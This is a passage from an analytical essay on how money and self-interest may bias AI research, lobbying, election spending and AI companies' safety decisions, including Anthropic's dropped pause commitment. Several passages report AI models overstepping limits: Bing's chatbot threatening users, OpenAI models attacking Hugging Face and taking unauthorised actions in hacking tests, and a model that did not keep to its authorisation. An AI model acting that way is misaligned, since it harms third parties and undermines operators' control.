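All four ratios are on the same side of 1, but each interval includes 1, so any one of them could be due to chance. Only the combined result is statistically significant, and the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance. In most of the studies they reviewed, the documents may also have differed in other ways, such as the drugs they covered. The evidence that money affects advice is therefore weaker than the evidence that it affects trials. Governments deciding on AI rules depend more on committees and opinion pieces than on anything like a clinical trial.

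### Ties and attention in AI research

Lundh and colleagues compared the conclusions of sponsored and independent studies. The best-known studies of money in AI research instead measure ties between researchers and companies or the attention that company-funded papers receive.

Abdalla and Abdalla searched the websites of computer science professors at the University of Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for ties to large technology companies. They found enough information about 33 professors who had published on AI ethics between 2015 and early 2020. Of these, 19 (58 percent) had at some point received a grant or award from such a company. The number with ties rose to 32 (97 percent) when Abdalla and Abdalla also counted past jobs, internships and funding for graduate study.

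The second figure leaves out 16 ethics professors whose websites gave too little information. If none of them had a link, the share would be 65 percent. The figure also includes links that may have ended decades earlier. Among all the professors who worked on AI, 58 percent of those with known funding had received company grants or awards, the same share as among those who wrote about ethics. Companies therefore don't seem to have singled out ethicists. Abdalla and Abdalla say that they can't prove any intention to influence academics, and that their results may not apply outside elite universities. The data also predate ChatGPT.

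In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) examined industry ties in 58,687 papers on natural language processing, the field that produced today's chatbots. About 28 percent had at least one author who worked for a company. The share stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018 and exceeded a third in 2024. Bosten and Kleinberg treat every such paper as having a conflict of interest, including papers on technical subjects with no obvious bearing on regulation. But they looked only at the employers listed on each paper, so they missed grants, shareholdings and past jobs. They report that the field's main professional association does not require authors to declare conflicts of interest at its conferences.

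*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) used citation counts to measure attention to about 50,000 papers from ten AI conferences.

| Funding | Papers | Median citations |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 4,801 | 86 |
| Public or non-profit | 25,190 | 44 |
| None declared | 19,820 | 10 |

Policymakers and their advisers may therefore be more likely to come across industry-funded work. But some of this work gets many citations because it is useful. One example is Meta's paper on PyTorch, a popular software library for building AI systems.

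The paper's full title also claims "greater insularity" for industry-funded research, meaning that it mostly cites other industry-funded research. Industry-funded papers cited one another about 2 percentage points more than other papers cited them. But papers with public or non-profit funding, and papers with no funding, had an even stronger tendency to cite papers from their own group. The study doesn't test whether industry-funded papers reach conclusions that suit their funders.

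The article by Bak-Coleman and colleagues is mainly an argument, but it includes a rough check on whether researchers disclose company funding. Meta's research blog names more than a thousand people who received its awards or fellowships, but a database search found only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledged funding from the company. Some recipients probably failed to disclose their funding. Others may never have published work that the award paid for, so the gap is not a count of violations.

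Researchers could check whether company money changes conclusions about AI by comparing company-funded and independent tests of the same model for the same fault. They could also, as Bosten and Kleinberg suggest, compare individual scientists' work before and after they join a company. Until someone does this, the idea that company money biases conclusions about AI rests mostly on evidence from medicine. AI researchers might be more susceptible to such bias than medical researchers because their field has fewer standard methods, or less susceptible because many of their papers are about how to build software rather than whether it is safe.

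### A dispute over undisclosed affiliations

In 2024 seventeen researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, which argued that policymakers should have strong evidence of a risk before committing to far-reaching rules. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, object that the article did not disclose five of the seventeen researchers' ties to companies. One was Meta's vice-president of AI research, and the others had co-founded companies such as Databricks, Together.ai and World Labs. Future AI rules might affect all these companies. Casper and colleagues describe the ties as "conveniently hidden" and the omission as a breach of research ethics.

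Since October 2024 the article has carried a note that several authors have unlisted affiliations and that it reflects only their personal views. The note does not identify those authors or the companies involved, so the charge of incomplete disclosure is correct. Calling the ties "hidden" is harder to justify, because companies are usually open about who founded them.

The ties do not show that the article is wrong or that any author's judgement was biased. Casper and colleagues list no company ties for the other twelve authors, who made the same argument.

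Casper and colleagues also argue that, whatever anyone's motives, a government that waits for strong evidence before it acts may never get it, because companies hold much of the evidence about AI's risks. They point out that Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, and that the company never published a report explaining why. They therefore recommend rules that would produce more evidence.

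Some critics compare calls for more evidence about AI with what defenders of tobacco said in the 1960s. The wording is similar, but a call for more evidence is a delaying tactic only if good evidence already exists. An honest sceptic would use the same words, so the similarity is weak evidence of an intent to delay.

### Election spending on both sides

Much of the political spending on AI in the United States goes through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate their spending with candidates. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that a network called Leading the Future started in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president and investors in the company. A rival network, Public First, started a few months later and says it supports tighter regulation. Its donors include the chief executive of Anthropic, OpenAI's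 competitor, who gave $1 million.

UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* reports a count by the broadcaster CNBC, based on official filings up to 20 October 2026, two weeks before the midterm elections.

| | Primaries | General election |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | About $26 million | About $8 million |
| Groups that want stronger safeguards | $32.1 million | $6.9 million |

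CNBC's total for all these groups was $78.5 million, about $5.5 million more than the sum of the table, so the categories may not cover everything. The figures also exclude lobbying expenses, which companies report separately, and some indirect political spending. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) notes that Leading the Future has a non-profit arm that can run advertisements about issues without naming its donors, and that the groups favouring tougher rules also have a transparency problem. Anthropic has given millions of dollars to a non-profit associated with Public First, on condition that the money is not spent on elections.

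The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future's Democratic committee spent $8.3 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had written an AI safety bill. A committee backed by Anthropic spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, 39 percent to 35 percent.

Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost in the general election. Public First called the result a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. But that verdict suited Public First, and the group had itself backed several losing Republicans through an affiliated committee, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Republicans also did badly across the country, so their defeats may have had little to do with AI.

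Leading the Future's victories are just as hard to interpret. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* cites a *Wired* report that the network supported dozens of winners but gave most of its money to candidates who already seemed likely to win. A group that backs likely winners will usually have a good record, whether or not its money helped them.

### Why spending does not reveal belief

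Suppose a company expects a proposed law to cost it $1 billion. If $10 million of advertising lowers the law's chance of passing by two percentage points, the advertising saves the company $20 million on average. It is worth buying whether the company's executives think AI is harmless or could kill thousands of people. We can therefore learn about *C* in the earlier formula, the cost of the rule to the company, from the spending, but almost nothing about *p*, the probability the executives give to serious harm.

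A donor who wants stricter rules may give money because he thinks a catastrophe is likely. His donation would be good evidence that he cares about the outcome, but it would not show whether he weighed the evidence fairly when estimating the risk. Anthropic's donations are even harder to interpret, because some critics claim that the company's warnings about AI serve its own profits.

The advertisements are also a poor guide to donors' beliefs. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns. One advertisement praised a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA", Donald Trump's political movement, while another called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior". The committees evidently told each group of voters what it wanted to hear.

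Besides the danger of AI, a central dispute between the two networks is whether Congress should pass a single national law that overrides state laws on AI. Someone could think AI is very dangerous and still prefer one national law to fifty different ones, or think it is fairly safe and want states to keep their powers.

Election spending may affect politicians' decisions more than their beliefs. Sacha Haworth, who runs a group critical of the technology industry, told *Wired* that Leading the Future wanted to intimidate lawmakers into keeping quiet about AI safety. A legislator who drops a bill because he fears millions of dollars of hostile advertising may be just as worried about AI as before. If many legislators did this, the result would resemble regulatory capture. Public First's money could put similar pressure on a legislator who thinks a safety bill is a mistake.

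### Foundations that fund AI safety

Wealthy donors also pay for research on AI's dangers. One of the largest funders is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, which gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The foundation has also supported fellowships that place specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies, where some work on AI policy.

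Foundation money can affect evidence in most of the same ways as company money. In the example of the twenty researchers, a foundation might fund five of those whose methods tend to find harm. If those five doubled their output, the field would produce 30 papers a year that find harm and 20 that don't, again without anyone changing their mind. A congressional adviser on a fellowship may give her honest opinion, but the foundation's money has helped decide which advisers the legislator hears from.

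Unlike companies, foundations usually have no product whose sales would suffer from a bad result. However, a donor may own shares in AI companies, and the researchers' jobs may depend on continued concern about AI. Foundations also don't control AI companies' internal records, so they have much less power to keep evidence from outsiders.

Medical research offers little evidence on how strongly non-financial interests affect advice. Nejstgaard and colleagues found one relevant study, which covered 12 guidelines on breast cancer screening. Guidelines with radiologists among their authors were about twice as likely to recommend routine screening, but with so few guidelines the difference could have been due to chance. Radiologists may also earn money from screening, so the study doesn't separate the effect of professional conviction from that of pay. A study of safety researchers whose salaries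 come from a foundation would have the same problem.

The studies of AI research can't show whether foundation money has an effect, because they include it in the neutral comparison group. Gnewuch and colleagues put non-profit funders in the same category as governments, and Bosten and Kleinberg count authors at non-profit organisations as free of industry ties. This grouping makes sense in a study of company influence, but it means the results don't compare biased research with unbiased research.

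The same disclosure rule should apply to company and foundation money. A professor who calls for strict regulation should mention the foundation that pays for her laboratory, just as one who calls for caution about regulation should mention the company she co-founded. The two kinds of money also overlap. Abdalla and Abdalla cite a news report that Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, received advice on which AI ethicists his private foundation should fund. A grant from that foundation would not have appeared in their count of company grants, even though Schmidt made his fortune at Google.

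## Warnings and decisions by people who profit from AI

The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have both warned that AI could end humanity, and both continue to build it. Critics tend to explain such statements by the speaker's interests, but they disagree about whether someone who profits from AI gains more by hiding its dangers or by exaggerating them.

### Two opposite charges

In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) argues that insiders play down the danger of AI. AI researchers' pay, share options, reputation and prospects depend on companies being free to develop the technology, so they will find it hard to accept that their product may be unsafe. Yampolskiy cites the novelist Upton Sinclair's remark that a man struggles to understand something if his salary depends on his not understanding it. Pride may have the same effect. Yampolskiy also quotes the researcher Seth Baum, who suggests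 that some people will reject the idea of a machine that can outperform them because it could threaten their sense of self-worth.

Yampolskiy compares AI companies with tobacco and oil companies, which he says knowingly denied the harm they did. That would be lying, but Sinclair's remark is about self-deception. Yampolskiy does not measure how common either is among AI researchers. As a safety researcher, he also has a professional stake in people taking AI risk seriously.

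In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, made the opposite charge, accusing Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025) reports the accusation in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*. After years of reporting on companies, Albergotti judged that Clark and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "aren't faking it".

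*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists several ways AI companies could benefit from fear of extinction. The fear makes their products sound powerful, which attracts publicity and investment, and makes jobs at the companies sound important. It could also lead governments to pass rules that only large companies can afford to follow, or distract governments from disputes over copyright and surveillance.

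The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, an Associated Press report from September 2026, quotes critics who think this is happening. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data company PitchBook, said the leading companies were building "a wall or a moat" around themselves and using safety as the reason. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, objected that talk of extinction draws attention away from existing dangers, such as the use of AI in war.

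Other critics point to the timing. Chinese companies now offer cheap models that customers can download and run themselves, and a Mozilla report from September 2026 put these and similar models only about four months behind the best American ones. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, calls it "very suspicious timing" for American companies to ask for a slower pace. But the American companies also asked soon after their own AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers, so the timing is equally consistent with real worry about safety. Loke thinks the companies have both motives. Max von Thun, who directs the European branch of the Open Markets Institute, also believes that many of these views are "very genuinely held", but he warns governments not to let the companies form "a safety cartel".

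*Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* (Lovely, December 2024) tested the charge that people who profit from AI exaggerate the risk of extinction. If fear of extinction were good for business, those who profit most should be spreading it. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were then technology firms, but Elon Musk was the only current head of a large technology company to say explicitly that AI could cause extinction. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea "overhyped". Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train large AI models, compared AI to a microwave oven, and he was still complaining of excessive alarm in September 2026.

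Yampolskiy's theory predicts these reassurances, which are also evidence against the idea that fear is good for the whole industry. They are weaker evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic, whose interests differ from Nvidia's. A chip maker sells to many AI companies and would lose from almost any slowdown, while a leading developer might gain from a rule that held back its rivals.

Self-interest can explain whatever an insider says about AI risk. A warning can be explained as an attempt to look powerful, and reassurance as an attempt to avoid regulation. Because self-interest explains both equally well, neither statement is evidence that it motivated her. To learn more, we need to look at what she said before she stood to profit from AI, what rules she supports, and what she has given up.

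### Baptists and bootleggers

A campaign can increase somebody's profits even if the campaigners are honest. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle illustrated this with American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, which gave politicians a respectable reason to pass them. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, profited because the laws closed their legal competitors for the day. The two groups didn't need to lie or communicate with each other.

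A researcher who fears a catastrophe and a company that wants fewer rivals might both ask the government to license AI developers. Bristow and colleagues say that academics and charities can promote corporate interests in this way without intending to. AI companies are unusual because the same company may employ both people who fear a catastrophe and people who want fewer rivals, and a founder with a fortune in shares may have both motives.

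Yandle's model is a reason to look at the details of the rules that people support. Bootleggers favoured closing the shops, but they would probably not have favoured more police raids on bootleggers. Similarly, a company that mainly wants profit can be expected to support rules in general but resist those that would cost it a lot.

OpenAI's record partly fits this description. *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial* (Salvaggio, 2026) compares the company's recent proposals with SB 1047, a California bill that would have required outside audits, incident reports and whistleblower protection. After the legislature passed the bill, OpenAI lobbied the governor to veto it, and he did. In 2026 the company itself proposed "auditing regimes" and "incident reporting".

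This looks like a company that wants credit for supporting regulation without accepting its burdens. Salvaggio mentions a kinder explanation, that OpenAI objected to the details or thought a single state shouldn't set such rules. The episode is weaker evidence that OpenAI wanted to shut out small competitors, because SB 1047 applied to the most advanced models and would have burdened mainly OpenAI and its largest rivals.

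Anthropic has faced a similar complaint. thezvi's *AI #191* reports that a draft bill the company had been showing to members of Congress was leaked. The draft was similar to an existing proposal, the FRONTIER Act, but weaker. A company that feared regulation would prefer the weaker bill, but so might one that wanted strict rules and thought Congress would reject them.

Regulatory capture doesn't always depend on fear. OpenAI has suggested giving the American government 5 percent of the company, worth about $42.6 billion. Mukunda argues in *Sam Altman offers a Trojan Horse to American taxpayers* that the government would then lose money whenever it restricted OpenAI's products. According to leaked accounts, OpenAI lost roughly $21 billion from its operations in 2025, and it had good reason to want a powerful shareholder. Talk of extinction would add little to this arrangement, which suggests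 that a company seeking to capture its regulator has simpler methods than frightening people.

### Fears older than the companies

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied to the charge of exaggeration in October 2026. He argued that experts with no company to promote are as worried as those with one, and that the companies' leaders were worried before they had companies.

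For the first claim he cites the AI Impacts survey's extinction forecasts, which came mostly from academics. He also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won computing's highest prize for developing deep learning, the method behind today's AI. In 2023 Hinton left Google to warn about the technology, and he put the chance that it would destroy humanity at 10 to 50 percent. Bengio began campaigning the same year. Yann LeCun, who shared the prize with them, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried.

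Alexander writes that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton worked at Google for years. Hinton left before he began campaigning, so the mistake does little to weaken Alexander's argument. Field's small survey also counts against Yampolskiy's argument. If company pay blinded researchers to the danger, those in companies should be much less worried than academics, but the two groups gave similar answers.

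Alexander supports the second claim by quoting what the leaders said at the time. Amodei was debating strategy with campaigners against AI risk in October 2013, when he did not work in the technology industry. Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI, that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and he called for governments to regulate it.

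These statements could not have been advertisements for a company that did not yet exist. After Amodei joined OpenAI, he expressed his fears to colleagues as well as to the public, and repeatedly told them that their work was too dangerous to release. In 2017 he hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested that AI companies might form a coalition to avoid a dangerous race. Hedley recalled that OpenAI's president kept asking how the company could raise more money and win. Amodei later left with several colleagues to found Anthropic.

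So the companies did not invent the fear, but they may still use it. Notes from the Circus' *The Doomsday Moat* argues that the industry made extinction part of its sales pitch, although the fear is older than the companies and Hinton is sincere. People who sincerely fear a danger may talk about it more once they sell protection against it. Quotations from 2015 show what the leaders feared then, but not why they chose to speak about it more loudly in 2026.

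Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. In his statement, as translated in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he claims that many company executives choose their words carefully to sound reasonable in the press but admit their fear in private. If he is right, these executives are more alarmed than their public statements suggest.

Two of his former colleagues who still worked at Anthropic supported parts of his account. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads research on alignment (making AI systems behave as intended), put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligent AI safe. Samuel Marks, another team leader, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more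 concerned they are". A company would be unlikely to advertise that it has no solution, so these statements are better evidence of real fear than a chief executive's speech.

### Who should build it

A sincere fear of AI doesn't settle whether a person should build it. Suppose a founder puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent if her company stays out of the race. If she weighed the evidence impartially, she would conclude that one more competitor would make everyone hurry and raise the chance to 21 percent. But she slightly overrates her team's care and concludes that her company would lower it to 19 percent, so she builds AI with a clear conscience. With either estimate, she could truthfully tell the public that the chance of catastrophe is about one in five.

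Nobody can measure whether an extra company makes the world one percentage point safer, so the founder's wishes can easily influence her answer. Evidence that she really fears AI does not rule out a strong bias on this question, which decides what she does. Altman's 2015 statement was already open to such a bias, because he hoped that regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", and most founders would place themselves among the good guys.

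Coxon wrote that employees at Anthropic understood the danger but thought no rival would act as responsibly as they would, so they had to get there first. He told *Scoop* that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pressing ahead (Mills, 2026). Marks named commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors as reasons companies keep building AI.

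Anthropic's employees may be right that their company is more responsible than its rivals. But if employees at a rival believe the same about their own company, at least one group is wrong.

Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic also hope that more powerful models will work out how to make later models safe. This belief is convenient because it implies that the profitable course is also the safe one, but it could still be true. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for voluntary steps to slow development and for binding rules on every company, even though he shares the hope.

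Amodei has acknowledged how strong the financial pull is, describing the trillions of dollars at stake as a "trap" in an essay, Quartz reports. Being aware of this pull may not help him much, since the agents in Moore's experiments knew that their role might bias them but badly underestimated how much.

People can also become attached to their work for reasons other than money. Bengio has said he came across arguments about the danger of AI years before 2023 and disregarded them, partly because he wanted to feel good about his research. This is a rare first-hand report of motivated reasoning about AI, from someone who was mainly an academic. But people often misjudge their own past motives, and Bengio may have disregarded the arguments partly because AI could do so little at the time.

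Hinton gave a different kind of reason when he left Google, telling *The New York Times* that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work if he had not. The excuse is sometimes sound, because if another group would have made the same discovery six months later, his contribution brought the danger forward by only six months. But everyone in the field can use it, and if they all do, they will together build something that none of them feels responsible for.

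Some people already fear AI when they join a company that builds it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had written about the dangers of AI for years while working for the foundation Coefficient Giving. When he moved to Anthropic in late 2025, he said he thought the technology had a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future. Anthropic's pay can't have caused this belief, because he held it before he arrived. But the pay could have affected his judgement that he would do more good inside the company than outside, and he may find that judgement harder to reverse after a few years there.

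Safety researchers outside the companies may have attachments too. The essay *What just happened?* argues that many of them were "emotionally and strategically committed" to almost never criticising people who misused arguments about making AI go well. Someone who hopes to influence a company, or whose friends work there, has a reason to think well of it even if it doesn't pay her.

### What a costly resignation shows

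Insiders can speak without losing anything, so people pay more attention to those who give something up. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he risked losing about $2 million in shares. His refusal is evidence of sincerity because he thought he might lose the money, whether or not he did.

Coxon left Anthropic after four months, giving up his first shares, which employees receive after six months. Alexander says these were probably worth millions of dollars, but Coxon has not published a figure. Mills points out that most others who resigned over safety had worked for years and had presumably already received their shares.

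A calculation with invented percentages illustrates how much more such a resignation reveals about an insider's sincerity than a warning does. An insider counts as sincere if she believes that AI could cause a catastrophe, and insincere if she doesn't. The last column below gives the likelihood ratio for each action.

| What the insider does | Share of sincere insiders | Share of insincere insiders | Effect on the odds of sincerity |
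|---|---|---|---|
| Warns the public | 80% | 40% | × 2 |
| Resigns at serious cost | 20% | 2% | × 10 |
| Does not resign in this way | 80% | 98% | × 0.82 |

Suppose a cynical listener thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a speaker is sincere, or odds of 1 to 4. A warning doubles the odds to 1 to 2, or 33 percent. A resignation that involves personal sacrifice multiplies the original odds by ten, to 10 to 4, or 71 percent. If the speaker both resigns and issues a warning, the listener should not multiply by both numbers. Nearly everyone who resigns in protest also explains why, so the warning adds almost no further evidence of sincerity.

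In this example, four out of five sincere insiders keep working on AI, so an insider's decision to stay only slightly lowers the odds that they are sincere, as the last row shows. This is a reply to the common objection that nobody who believed AI might kill everyone would keep working on it.

The factor of ten holds only if resigning is unattractive to people who don't believe in the danger. Resigning can bring fame. Coxon's announcement had more than 115 million views within two days. Resigning can also lead to a new career, as it did for Kokotajlo, who now runs an organisation that campaigns on AI safety. If 10 percent rather than 2 percent of insincere insiders would resign for such reasons, a resignation would only double the odds, as a warning does.

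Coxon also kept shares in OpenAI, his former employer. NDTV reports that when a Stanford professor asked why he didn't give them up, he answered, "I like money, bro. I agree, it's blood money." These shares make his interests harder to judge. If a slowdown would make OpenAI less valuable, calling for one went against his financial interest. If fear raises the value of AI companies, as some critics believe, his warning could have made him richer.

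His other statements are more persuasive because they weaken his own case. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat its competitors, and he told the Stanford audience that he was unsure whether he should have left. A campaigner who cared only about effect would probably have left out both points. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* also notes that he called the companies' safety work inadequate given the pressure on it, but not fake.

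The calculation estimates whether a person believes what she says, not whether AI is dangerous, and sincere people are often wrong. How far her belief should change our estimate of the danger depends on a separate likelihood ratio. Suppose that 60 percent of insiders would sincerely fear a catastrophe if AI were going to cause one, and 40 percent would fear it even if AI were going to be safe, because people with that fear tend to seek out the job. Learning for certain that one insider sincerely fears a catastrophe would then multiply the odds of catastrophe by 1.5. A listener who had put the chance at 10 percent should raise it to about 14 percent.

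### Refuting a claim by its motive

The opposite mistake is to think a claim must be false because the speaker profits from it. Philosophers call this the genetic fallacy, which means judging a belief by its source instead of the evidence for it.

Suppose Sacks is right that fear helps Anthropic's business, and that Clark would issue the same warnings whether or not AI was dangerous. The warnings then have a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's mind. A listener who had put the danger at 10 percent should keep that estimate. She would commit the fallacy if she lowered it to zero because someone who profits from the warnings agreed with her. It would be equally wrong to conclude that AI is dangerous because the people who say it is not, such as Huang and LeCun, make money from it.

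Motives matter most when we have to take someone's word. Clark has written that developers are "growing" systems they don't fully understand and that may learn to improve themselves. Anyone with the expertise can assess that argument without trusting him. But if Anthropic says that a model behaved well in a test that no outsider saw, the company's interest in the result is a good reason to want confirmation.

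The people who make these accusations have motives too. Sacks is a venture capitalist who served a government that wanted faster AI development. Albergotti calls Sacks's theory a "convenient line" for people in that government who shared this aim. These motives don't prove the theory wrong either.

### Dropping a promise to pause

A company's decisions can be more informative than its statements because a wrong decision may cost it a lot. But a decision can serve both safety and profit, and the company will normally mention only safety.

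In 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, voluntary rules that required stronger safeguards as its models became more capable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pausing development if a model was about to reach the next capability level and adequate safeguards were not ready. Anthropic removed this commitment in February 2026.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its tests had turned out to be ambiguous. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that they carried little risk of helping someone make a weapon. But a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high either. Governments had done less than the company hoped, and one company might be unable to achieve some of the planned safeguards alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid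 slowing development* reports that an executive was blunter, telling *Time* magazine that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The change also suited Anthropic financially. A long pause would have sent customers to its rivals. In June 2026, four months after the change, the company filed confidentially to go public, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion.

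Anthropic dropped the old promise shortly before it might have had to keep it. The employee who led the rewriting explained in a personal account, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that within two years its models would cross thresholds requiring protection against hackers backed by governments. The employee saw no plausible way to provide that protection in time without a pause, possibly of several years, or something just as disruptive.

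This timing is suspicious, but the argument about competitors was not new. In 2023 the research organisation METR, which developed the idea of such policies with the same employee, suggested an escape clause. A company could carry on if its rivals were creating unacceptable risks and it had tried everything else, but it would have to tell its employees, board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. The employee now thinks this wording assumed clearer evidence than companies can get and would tone it down, though a company gives up less if it can carry on without such an admission.

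The employee also addresses critics' fear that a flexible policy leaves more room for motivated reasoning. The employee calls this fair as far as it goes, but replies that rigid promises can commit a company to measures that do little for safety. While Anthropic was preparing for the next level under the old policy, its assessment of risk also seemed to be under "distortive pressure". Such pressure might arise if a finding of high risk would stop the company's work for years, because the people assessing the risk would then have a strong reason not to find it.

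With the promise removed, assessors may find it easier to admit that a model is dangerous, because the admission no longer triggers a pause. But the people who decide what to do next would lose a fortune by stopping, and any company in a race can say at any time that stopping alone would achieve nothing. The employee accepts that a unilateral pause might one day be the best way to raise the alarm, but Anthropic would judge whether that day had come.

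Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety research team at Anthropic, resigned two weeks before the change. He wrote in his letter that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*. He did not say why he was leaving, so we can't treat it as a comment on the policy.

### Letters, pauses and delays

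In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed a letter about using AI to develop AI. Nolan reports that they asked for tools that would make it possible to slow this work deliberately. Many of them probably own shares that would lose value in a slowdown, so the letter seems to go against their financial interest.

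But each of them gave up little by signing. One signatory among 1,300 is unlikely to be punished, and a tool for slowing down might never be used. A slowdown that applied to every company would also leave their competitive positions much the same. In the calculation above, signing is therefore more like a warning than a resignation. The letter is better evidence of how many people were worried, since it shows that Coxon's worry extended beyond the few who quit.

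OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training that summer. They said this was to investigate incidents in which their models had taken unauthorised actions during tests of hacking ability. In the best-known case, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nolan attributes the pauses partly to the employees' letter.

The companies had other reasons to pause. Another attack could have brought lawsuits, new laws or a lower share price. Coxon claims that AI companies only "give lip service to slowing down" to stop their employees from leaving in large numbers. A company that actually paused to keep valuable staff would be acting out of self-interest, but its employees' fears would have given it that reason to pause.

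What a company gives up by pausing depends on how long the pause lasts and what other work continues. OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model. By late September it had paused training again, and a spokesperson mentioned this when the Associated Press asked what the company stood to gain from its warnings. The pause therefore had some value as publicity. The decision may still have been sincere, because a company that pauses for good reasons will also want people to know.

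OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI lost sales and gave its competitors time. But a released model that broke into customers' systems could have cost it far more, so a company that cared only about money might have made the same choice. The decision is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do if the harm were slow or hard to trace.

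Outsiders can occasionally check a stated reason against the order of events. In September 2026, Altman said it would be inadvisable for OpenAI to list its shares that year, mainly because of growing concern about AI safety, according to the Israeli newspaper Globes. But Mukunda had written during the summer, before Coxon resigned, that the listing had already slipped towards 2027, when investors doubted whether OpenAI could pay for its computing commitments. Safety may have made Altman more certain about the delay, but it can't have been the original cause if the concern he cited came later. Anthropic's leaders were calling for a slower pace in the same weeks, and their company went ahead with its plans to list.

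## Trials of measures against biased judgement

When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, nobody outside the company could enforce it. Governments can try to reduce bias in other ways, by changing who pays the people who judge, making them disclose their interests, or trying to change how they reason. Researchers have tested all these measures, but nearly always on questions with checkable answers.

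### Changing who pays the auditor

A company that hires its own auditor can switch to another if it dislikes the report. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a reform of this arrangement in Gujarat, India, where the most polluting kinds of factory must submit a yearly audit of their emissions.

Gujarat already had rules to keep auditors honest. It certified audit teams, limited each to 15 plants a year and stopped a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. It could also strike off auditors who filed false reports. Yet plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that cost roughly 40,000 to do properly, so many auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

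The researchers took 473 plants around the state's two largest cities and randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system for two years.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, at a negotiated price | A central fund, at a fixed 45,000 rupees |
| Who received the report | The plant and the regulator | The plant and the regulator |
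| Who checked the readings | Nobody | Engineering colleges, which repeated a random 20 percent without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Higher pay for more accurate auditors in the second year |

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also repeated some readings at plants under the old system. At those plants, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed pollution within the legal limit. The new system cut such false readings by 80 percent. For particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, auditors under the old system reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit when 59 percent did, according to a summary by Duflo and colleagues.

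The improvement can't be due to better auditors, because some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution under the new one.

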